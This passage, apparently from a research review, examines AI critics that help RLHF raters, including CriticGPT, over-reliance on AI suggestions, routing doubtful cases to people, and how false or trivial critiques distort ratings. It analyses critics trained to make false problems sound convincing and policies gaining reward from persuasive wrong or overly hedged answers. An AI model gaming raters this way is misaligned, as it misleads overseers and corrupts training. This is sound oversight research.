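The length modifier sets how much each additional highlight adds to a critique's score. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a reward score of 0.7. The short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95 with a modifier of 0.05, but the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4 with a modifier of 0.2. The researchers tried four values, corresponding to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths found during the search. Unless they specify otherwise, "CriticGPT" in their results means the 50th-percentile version, which averages four highlights.

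Forcing CriticGPT to comment would presumably add false problems by itself. The search compensates by discarding most of the comments it generates, but this works only if the reward model can recognise the bad ones. The reward model learned from contractors' rankings and does not run the program, so a made-up problem that sounds plausible enough to fool contractors could get past it too.

Each value of the modifier gives a different balance between comprehensive critiques and spurious claims. The values trace a Pareto frontier, where the critic can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Developers can choose a point on it when deploying the critic. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but did not make them highly precise, so both training and the search contribute to CriticGPT's precision.

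The best balance for RLHF between catching bugs and reporting false ones depends on how much a false problem harms training compared with a missed bug. To find it, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect a separate set of ratings and train a separate policy for each balance, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

### Where people working with the critic end up

Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. They reported false problems and nitpicks at rates between those of contractors alone and CriticGPT alone.

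On natural bugs, the teams of humans and critics reached a combination of thoroughness and accuracy that the critic alone couldn't match at any setting of the length modifier. This is the study's strongest evidence that people can still improve the work of a critic that finds more bugs than they do.

Contractors often kept CriticGPT's pre-filled comments unchanged or deleted them, but they edited comments less often and seldom added their own. This suggests that their main contribution was to filter the comments. That division of labour makes sense if deleting a false comment is easier than finding a bug, but it means that the team will usually miss any bug that CriticGPT misses.

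Contractors working with CriticGPT reported more false problems than those working alone, so they let through some false claims that they probably would not have made themselves. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing such claims.

Filtering also did not make the critiques more popular. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's to those of unaided people 62.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Either raters care less about false problems than about missed ones, or they do not always notice the false ones.

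### Answers already rated flawless

Natural bugs that people overlook matter most to RLHF because answers containing them receive undeserved reward. The main comparison included none of these bugs, but a separate test came closer to covering them. The researchers took a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT write one critique of each answer, without the search. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they fell outside the material CriticGPT had trained on.

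When the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer and could see the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that another contractor had called flawless.

The 24% and 6% figures come from different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques make a reviewer four times as likely to notice a serious flaw. Contractors in the 24% group reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the answers in the 6% group had not been selected this way. If CriticGPT is any good at picking out bad answers, flagged answers would get worse ratings even from a reviewer who never saw the critique.

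The comparison also depends on how many answers the critic flagged, which McAleese and colleagues don't report in their description of the test. If it flagged a quarter of them, reviewers using its critiques would have found serious problems in 6% of all answers, the same as with an unaided second opinion. If it flagged half, they would have found serious problems in 12%. A cleaner test would take only flagged answers and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers.

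No one independently checked the lowered ratings, so contractors may have lowered some of them because they believed a false problem. The paper's claim that CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in this data relies on the judgement of people who had just read its critiques.

The result is still useful for deciding which answers to review again, even if selection explains all of it. A developer who can do only a limited number of second reviews would find about four times as many poorly rated answers per review by following the critic's flags as by choosing at random. Starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highest found even more per review and reduced the number of false problems. The other 76% of flags each required a review that did not substantially change the rating.

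### Choosing the program that works

McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment in which they could check the raters' verdicts directly, and it went badly. They used hard problems similar to those in programming competitions, where a set of tests determines whether a solution is correct. For each problem, they found one solution that passed and one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each and had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code.

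Results improved slightly with the critiques, but chance could explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. ChatGPT rarely solved such problems, so they sampled it many times to get a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique and could not spot the remaining bugs. They also used an early critic without the search, so a later version might have done better.

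This experiment resembles RLHF more closely than the main comparison does, since raters chose between two answers and the correct answer was known. The failing programs were a model's own mistakes on problems where people struggled to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, so they are closer than planted bugs to the persuasive errors in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming run. In the main results the critic found more bugs than the contractors did, but this experiment shows that its comments may still not improve the choice that training depends on.

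### Short programs and planted bugs

The programs in the study were short, with answers in the training data averaging between about 310 and 400 tokens. No task involved several files or searching a larger project. McAleese and colleagues note that this resembles the work ChatGPT did in 2024, but not that of the coding agents they expected to follow.

They also consider the difference between planted and natural bugs a key weakness, and they suggest training models to plant more realistic ones. Later work shows that this is difficult. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), a single model alternates between breaking programs and repairing them. When a broken program only had to fail a test, the bugs could become less realistic, so the researchers had to tie them to examples from reference sources. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports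 that with simple instructions, a model's bugs became superficial one-line changes. Its researchers also turned the model's failed repairs into new bugs, which are mistakes a model really made. Both projects trained models to fix code, and neither tested critiques on human raters.

Every program in the two main test sets contained a known bug, so the comparison does not show how often CriticGPT's critiques would stop a rater from approving a correct program, which is the main danger of false problems. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a policy on assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics might introduce new, consistent biases.

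When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it was beginning to bring similar models into its rating pipeline. In a later OpenAI post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz had devised CriticGPT's search method. The post is about a tool that reviews code for developers, so it is unclear from the post whether OpenAI ever used CriticGPT to help raters.

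The newer reviewer can explore a whole project and run its code. When the team gave a GPT-5 model those abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A critic that can run code can test a suspected bug before reporting it, whereas CriticGPT had to leave that testing to the rater.

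## The case that AI help gives raters new errors

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT accepted false problems that they probably would not have reported alone. The case against assisted ratings is based on the fact that all of those errors came from one critic. Raters who follow an assistant replace their own blind spots with the assistant's, so everyone who uses it ends up with the same ones.

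Developers can average out mistakes that raters make independently. If five people judge each answer and each is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 16% of the time. Now suppose an AI assistant cuts each person's error rate to 20%, but they all follow it and so are wrong about the same answers. The majority will then be wrong 20% of the time, more often than without the assistant, and hiring more raters won't help.

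There is some evidence that assisted raters share mistakes in this way. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, in which people who corrected machine-generated labels made errors that were more systematic than those of people who labelled from scratch. Beck's team also warns that agreement between raters, which developers often take as a sign of quality, can be misleading when all the raters have seen the same suggestions.

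*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and the labels shifted towards the model's own. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate models, the scores for some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subjective tasks have no fixed right answers, so the shift doesn't prove that the labels got worse, but it shows how an assistant can make a model look better by changing the labels used to evaluate it.

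### When correcting takes more work than accepting

It is easiest to count how often people accept wrong suggestions when the right answer is known, and Beck and colleagues chose a task of this kind. They had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. For each table, workers saw a value for a given year and category "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves and planted errors modelled on those of real language models. Each person checked ten tables, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

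Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who only had to mark the error. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was similar, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work made people more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. CriticGPT's pre-filled reviews may have had a similar effect, because keeping a comment took no work.

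People caught far fewer of the errors that took more understanding to spot. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, though fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about their attitudes.

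The experiment shows that people accept many wrong suggestions. Everyone in it received suggestions, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better without them.

### When the assistant is better than the rater

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

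The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people managed 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

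Developers want critique assistance most for answers that raters cannot judge well alone. If the critic is the better judge of those answers, adding a rater may make the verdict less accurate than the critic's own. This matters less if the developer needs a human verdict, because the relevant comparison is then with unassisted raters, and assistance improved raters' results on average. A developer who could use the AI's verdict directly has less reason to involve a rater.

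The experiments varied widely, and the average hides much of that variation. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference overall, which gives little support to the idea that explanations make an assistant safer to follow.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If raters help most on cases where they are better than the AI, developers could send them only those cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

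The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It divides a sentence into claims, searches the web, and selects exact quotations as evidence. Then it explains whether the evidence supports each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. Verdicts with higher confidence were more accurate, which routing requires.

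The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They could search the web, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them raised this to 80.6%.

The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the remaining 280 sentences. On those sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences than the AI alone. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, which somewhat inflates the result, though a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

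### What the raters saw

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 raters. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last saw two opposing fact-checks. Every display included a warning that the information could be misleading.

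The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

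The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. On sentences the AI misjudged, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than chance. This over-reliance doesn't show in the overall figure, because across all sentences these raters were still slightly more accurate than raters with no help.

A majority vote could turn that slight advantage into a loss. If raters made their mistakes independently and the sentences within each column were equally hard, a majority of five unaided raters would be right about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for five raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts. The real difference is probably smaller, since unaided raters share some mistakes too.

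Showing the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance. The AI was at most 62% confident about any of these sentences, and the display described such values as low. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence score still did significantly worse than unaided raters, whether or not they also saw its evidence and reasoning. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse, but that difference could be due to chance.

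In a further test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but this did not solve the problem either. Unaided raters became better at judging the sentences that the AI had misjudged, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. Over-reliance therefore does not seem to be caused only by a lack of effort.

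### Why quotations alone did not mislead

Raters who saw only search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found useful, accurate sources even for sentences it then misjudged. Leaving out its verdict would let raters use those sources without repeating its mistake.

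Selecting quotations seems to have helped. Raters who saw the search results without selected quotations scored 68.7%, about the same as unaided raters. All the displays made raters slower, and quotations added more time than some of the others.

In the display with two opposing fact-checks, one argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, each with its own evidence, reasoning and verdicts. Raters who saw this display no longer over-relied on the AI, but they also no longer benefited when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group. They may have ignored the display, which contained twice as much text as the next longest. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue for both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

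One reply to the case against AI help is that over-reliance depends on what the display contains, and these results support it. Whether the same AI misled raters on the same sentences depended on how much of its output they saw. The finding about reasoning and verdicts is statistically strong, but the overall benefit of quotations is less certain (p = 0.023). If none of the nine displays had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that at least one would show a difference this large.

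### The benefit disappears with practice

The researchers needed more ratings per sentence to see what quotations added to routing, so they repeated that experiment and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The raters' majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and routing with quotations reached 91.3% accuracy overall.

The gain was measured against the 89.3% from the first round, when the raters had less experience. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to it. A later round, in which more experienced raters worked with and without help at the same time, suggests that practice did contribute.

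| Method | Earlier rounds | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Unaided individual raters | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Routing, unaided majority vote | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Routing, majority vote with quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Routing, majority vote with everything shown | not tested | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI alone, but quotations now added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Showing everything lowered individual raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

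In the later round, raters who saw everything may also have tended to make the same errors. With the best threshold for each display, replacing individual ratings with a majority vote raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points for raters who saw quotations, but by only 0.2 points for those who saw everything. Shared errors could explain the smaller gain, but the difference is only about a dozen sentences, and the researchers did not test it.

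Developers often employ the same raters for months, so the later round probably reflects their situation better. Its results suggest that routing can still help once raters have practice, while the choice of display matters mainly because a bad one does harm.

### Mistakes the AI is sure of

Routing protects raters from many of the AI's errors, but it also prevents them from correcting any error the AI makes with confidence. The AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. The other 125 got no human review, and they make up about three-quarters of the errors that remained in the study's best result, which was 91.3% accuracy.

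Jain also led a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It combined the judgements of more than 400 people with those of GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have added up to 8.9 points. Routing missed most of that gain because the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions.

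The deception tasks most closely resemble the problem of misleading answers. Participants read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and judged whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. On these tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A system that used this confidence to decide which cases to send to people would therefore do no better than picking them at random.

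For questions on which the AI had low confidence, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. They interpret this as over-reliance, but people did no worse than they had alone, so the result shows only that the help was less useful when the AI was wrong. Participants tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct, which is a reason to be careful about the order in which a display presents two sides.

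### From fact-checks to critiques

Critiques are more like the display that caused the most over-reliance than the one that avoided over-reliance. A critique alleges a flaw and gives reasons, much as the fact-checker gave a verdict and its reasoning. Without the allegation, a critique might be only a highlighted passage or a quotation from a source. The DeepMind result suggests that this would mislead raters less, but it would also be much less useful, because raters would again have to work out what was wrong. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues added quotations to critiques and found that raters noticed no more flaws than without them.

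How easily a rater can check a critique also depends on the kind of evidence available. A fact-checker can often find a web page that settles a claim. A critic of a program could provide an input that makes it fail, and the rater could run the program on that input. A critic of a long argument may have no such evidence, so the rater has to follow the critic's reasoning or ignore it.

Fact-checks and critiques also lead to different errors. A fact-checker can wrongly approve or wrongly reject a sentence, while a critic can only object or not object. Jain and colleagues report accuracy by whether the AI's verdict was right, without separating true sentences from false ones, so their figures can't be converted into approval rates for correct and wrong answers.

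The sentences in the DeepMind study came from ordinary Gemini answers. The researchers did not select them for having misled anyone or train a model to get false sentences past the raters or their assistant, so the AI's mistakes were accidental. But a policy trained on assisted ratings would have its answers judged repeatedly with the same assistant's help, and it would gain reward whenever it produced a false claim that the assistant supported. If the claim also made the assistant confident, routing would keep it away from human raters.

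## When false and trivial critiques cost more than real ones save

Raters act on some of a critic's false comments as well as its correct ones. Critiques therefore widen the gap between the approval rates of correct answers (a_c) and wrong ones (a_w) only if a_w falls by more percentage points than a_c.

### Two critics that catch the same flaws

The numbers in this example are invented. Unassisted raters approve 90% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones, a margin of 42 points. A critic reports a real flaw in 70% of wrong answers, and raters accept 90% of these reports, so they accept a report of a real flaw in 63% of wrong answers.

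The example assumes that raters who would have approved an answer reject it if they accept a critique, and that nothing else the critic writes changes the verdict. It also assumes that raters are equally likely to receive and accept a critique whether they would have approved or rejected the answer on their own. Under these assumptions, raters approve 48% × 37%, or about 18%, of wrong answers. The effect on correct answers depends on the false problems the critic reports.

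| | No critic | Cautious critic | Over-eager critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in which the critic reports a false problem | – | 30% | 60% |
| False reports that raters accept | – | 30% | 80% |
| Approval of correct answers | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 48% | 18% | 18% |
| Margin | 42 points | 64 points | 29 points |

Both critics find the same real flaws, but one raises the margin by about half and the other cuts it by nearly a third.

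More generally, let d be the share of wrong answers with an accepted real flaw and f the share of correct answers with an accepted false problem. The new margin is

a_c × (1 − f) − a_w × (1 − d)

so critiques raise the margin when a_w × d is greater than a_c × f. Here the break-even value of f is about 34%. It is lower for better raters, who have fewer mistakes to correct. If they approved only 20% of wrong answers unaided, false problems would cancel the benefit once raters accepted them in 14% of correct answers.

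Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because critics and raters tend to notice the same obvious flaws. In the extreme case, the 63% of wrong answers with accepted critiques would include all of the 52% that raters would have rejected anyway. Approval of wrong answers would then fall only to 37%, and the cautious critic would raise the margin by three points.

The margin can also grow while the ratings become less accurate. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the cautious critic lowers rating accuracy from 86% to 82%, because there are so many correct answers to reject by mistake. The policy still gains more from each additional correct answer than it did without the critic.

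### What a nitpick does to a rating

A nitpick is true, so a rater who checks it has no reason to dismiss it. Nitpicks do harm by lowering ratings more for answers that have more minor flaws to point out.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detailed answer deserves 6 out of 7 and a vague one 5, and that each nitpick lowers the rating by half a point. The critic finds four small faults in the detailed answer and one in the vague one. The ratings become 4 and 4.5, and the reward model learns to score the vague answer higher.

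A policy trained on ratings affected by AI nitpicks could earn higher ratings by making fewer specific claims, hedging the rest, and adding precautions against likely complaints. In code, these precautions might be extra checks on unusual inputs, like those that helped a faulty cinema program win approval in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study. This is an inference, as no experiment appears to have trained a policy on such ratings and looked for bland or defensive answers. The nearest support is a warning from Trębacz and colleagues about the automated checks that OpenAI uses to train coding models. They write that a model trained too hard to satisfy these checks may learn to produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs", but they report no test of this.

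Trivial comments can also make a critic look more accurate than it is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had a panel judge the flags that AI reviewers raised on clean copies of scientific papers. On 15 machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags, 12 of them false. With a more structured prompt, it raised 69, nine of them false. The share of false flags rose from 9% to 13% because the structured prompt mainly removed comments on general issues, which were rarely wrong. True nitpicks would lower the share of false flags in the same way as those comments did, though the comments themselves were not necessarily trivial. A developer who compared only the percentages would choose the less structured prompt, even though it produced more false flags.

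### How often critics fault correct answers

A solution can be flawed even when its final answer is correct. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic rejected 181 of 195 solutions with correct answers. Human reviewers checked eight of the rejections and agreed with all of them. Counting every objection to a solution with a correct answer as false would have made this critic look far worse than it was. A fair measure of false critiques needs solutions whose reasoning experts have checked.

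*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) assembled such solutions in several fields. Its science questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics. Twenty validators, 17 with relevant PhDs, reviewed a correct step-by-step solution to each question and fixed it where necessary. They also reviewed a flawed solution and usually rewrote it to fool non-experts who had time to search the internet. The researchers then asked AI models whether each solution was correct and, if not, where it went wrong.

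The table shows how two of these models did on four kinds of solution. The figures for correct solutions are calculated from the published scores.

| Solutions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: flawed ones caught | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct ones called flawed | o3-mini: flawed ones caught | o3-mini: correct ones called flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 96% | 62% | 96% | 45% |
| Applying theorems | 94% | 47% | 99% | 23% |
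| Short programs | 90% | 40% | 98% | 3% |
| Medical exam questions | 56% | 6% | 78% | 0% |

On the science questions, both models caught the same share of flawed solutions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly objected to far more of the correct ones. A model can therefore report more false problems without catching more flaws. On the medical questions, the models instead passed many flawed answers. Recchia's team had chosen mostly questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, and the flawed answers came from GPT-4. A critic's record on one kind of task is a poor guide to how often it will report false problems on another.

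Detecting that a solution is flawed is also easier than finding the flaw. GPT-4o called 75% of the flawed science solutions flawed but named the right error in only 41%. A Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the expert's, so these figures are less certain. When the rating is yes-or-no, a rater who believes a mistaken objection to a flawed solution still correctly rejects it, but one who checks the objection and finds it false may approve the solution.

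To apply the earlier formula to these scores, suppose raters have the same invented approval rates as before, accept 90% of correctly named flaws, and ignore critiques that name the wrong flaw in a wrong answer. On the science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right error in 53% of flawed solutions and o3-mini in 62%. Claude's critiques would lower the margin if raters accepted more than about 41% of its false reports on correct solutions. For o3-mini, the threshold would be about 67%. Recchia's team did not use raters, so we don't know whether people would accept that many.

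Newer models do better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added OpenAI's o3. Its score on the science questions implies that it marked at most about a third of the correct solutions as flawed. On the medical questions, the best model identified the expert's error in 80% of flawed answers, up from 66% in the earlier tests.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of prompt and found that they frequently judged correct code as failing its requirements. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models answered requests for recommendations, some of which rested on a false premise. These models, by contrast, wrongly objected to only 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%), but they missed about half of the false premises. One likely reason for the difference is that RPCBench tests whether models object unprompted, while a critic for raters is told to look for flaws.

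*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to correct ones, in every pairing of models it tested. For programming contest problems, 65–85% of the invented objections came from tracing the program incorrectly, and a rater would have to redo the trace to discover the mistake. The AI peer reviewers also erred more often where checking is hard. The panel judged 3% of the leading systems' flags about general issues false, compared with 30% of those about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% of those about mathematics in machine learning papers.

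### Why critics report too much

Suppose a critic earns one point for each real flaw it reports and loses c points for each false one. If it thinks a suspected flaw has probability p of being real, reporting it pays when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point, the critic should report only suspicions that are more likely true than false. With a penalty of three points, it should be at least 75% sure. Without any penalty, it should report every suspicion, however weak.

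Developers usually include some penalty for false or trivial critiques, but the ratings they collect can make it too small. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that long critiques covering many points typically score higher on comprehensiveness and on catching a particular bug. A false problem doesn't lower the critic's score if the contractor doesn't recognise it as false.

CriticGPT's training therefore gave it an incentive to make false problems sound convincing, for example by citing a line number or describing an input that supposedly makes the code fail. No experiment appears to have shown a critic learning to do this from human raters, and CriticGPT reported fewer false problems than ChatGPT, so other effects of training can outweigh the incentive.

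Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, provide some evidence that a preferred critique is not always a useful one. They trained some critics on a larger model's preferences between critiques, and rewarded others for critiques that led a model to improve its answer. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the revised answer to the original. For critics based on Llama-3-8B, this figure fell from 75.8% to 72.9% after training on preferences but rose to 84.3% after training on revisions. Among four other starting models, training on preferences produced a large gain in one and little or no gain in the other three. Training on revisions did better than training on preferences for every model.

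The comparison somewhat favors the second method, which trained critics on nearly the same measure the researchers used to test them. It also does not show whether critics learn to persuade people, because a model supplied all the preferences. But it suggests that developers should not assume a better-looking critique will do more to improve an answer.

### Judging an answer and helping to improve it

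Rewarding a critic when its feedback leads to better revisions creates a different problem. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) and its ability to give useful feedback (helpfulness). In the paper's setup, one model (the actor) solves a mathematics problem, the critic comments, and the actor revises its solution. The correct answer is known, so a program can check both attempts.

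The researchers first tried rewarding the critic only through the actor's revision. Rewarding it for a correct revision, or for an improvement over the first attempt, made it too conservative. It preserved right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. They then gave 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. The critic became too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but also risking making more right ones wrong. Under each reward, it got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other.

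Their solution trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only when its verdict on the original answer is correct. The second also rewards it for correct revisions. To preserve the critic's judgement, the second stage keeps the verdict reward and adds a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. CTRL, an earlier method, rewards the critic only through revisions.

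| Critic | Critic's verdict correct | Actor's final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.7% |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| CTRL | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Critique-RL | 85.2% | 58.4% |

Rewarding verdicts seems to matter more than giving them a separate training stage. With a smaller model, verdict accuracy on the same problems was 66.5% after imitation, 79.7% without the first stage, and 82.8% with both stages.

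The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar problems. When a different actor supplied the answers, a Critique-RL critic judged 93% of them correctly on a set of MATH problems but only 51% on TheoremQA, which covers several fields and was not part of its training. Critics trained by other methods scored between 21% and 24% on TheoremQA, about what they would have scored by approving every answer, since the actor was right 22% of the time.

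The main obstacle to using the verdict reward in RLHF is that it requires knowing which answers are right. Xi's team also tried the method on news summaries, where no program can check the answer, and treated a reward model's scores as the truth. The critic's scores came much closer to the reward model's, but if that model shares raters' mistakes, the critic would learn them too. Developers can plant bugs, as in CriticGPT's training, to get answers known to be wrong, but to penalise a critic for reporting false problems they would also need answers known to be right, which take experts longer to establish.

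The reader of the critiques was also a model, which the researchers had trained to follow them faithfully. A human rater might ignore a bad critique or misunderstand a good one, so the gains may be larger or smaller with people.

### What deployed reviewers leave out

OpenAI made precision the priority for its Codex code reviewer, which comments on changes that programmers or AI systems propose. Trębacz and colleagues write that they accepted modestly lower recall because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to have a high expected value, which they define as

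P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug would take up 60 minutes of a developer's time later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that saves two minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes five. These times are invented, but the team also concludes that some stylistic comments, such as pointing out a typo in a personal research notebook, are not worth making.

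Developers can adjust the balance between precision and recall by instructing the reviewer to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. Giving the reviewer more computing time mostly reduced false alarms and improved its calibration, so higher precision does not always require lower recall.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments. For changes written by people, they do so in response to 53% of comments. These figures suggest that many comments are useful, but they do not measure precision. An author may follow a trivial comment because that is quicker than arguing with it, or ignore a correct one because the bug does not matter yet.

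Precision matters more when real failures are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators that check AI output at MagicSchool, an educational AI company. Even at a 1% false alarm rate, false alarms far outnumbered real failures and overwhelmed the analysts. If ten of 10,000 replies were bad, for example, that rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real failure. The company made its evaluators less sensitive and checked that they still caught a collection of severe failures. For critical cases, it used panels of judges in which one passing verdict was enough to clear a reply. This reduces false alarms, but a real failure also gets through if any judge misses it.

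Trębacz's team takes the opposite approach with the automated checks used in training, prioritising catching mistakes and accepting over-sensitivity. Those checks can use extra information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks, and no person has to read every alarm. The worked example gives this approach some support. Even the over-eager critic left a margin of 29 points, so the policy would still gain by being right more often. But that holds only if false alarms fall evenly on correct answers. If they fall more often on answers that are long, specific or unusual, the policy can gain by avoiding those qualities instead of avoiding errors.

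When a critic assists RLHF raters, they have to read and check its comments, as people do with a deployed reviewer. Its false alarms can also affect what the policy learns, as false alarms from a training check can.

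## Whether assisted ratings produce a model that misleads less

Developers collect ratings to train a policy, so a critic that improves the ratings has succeeded only if the policy trained on them improves too. More accurate ratings don't guarantee this, because training responds to differences between ratings. In the invented example below, critiques lower the approval of every kind of wrong answer but increase the reward a policy gains from persuasion.

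| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of plain wrong answers | 30% | 10% |
| Approval of persuasive wrong answers | 48% | 38% |
| Persuasion advantage | 18 points | 28 points |
| Persuasive share of wrong answers, before training | 10% | 10% |
| Persuasive share of wrong answers, after training | 40% | 65% |

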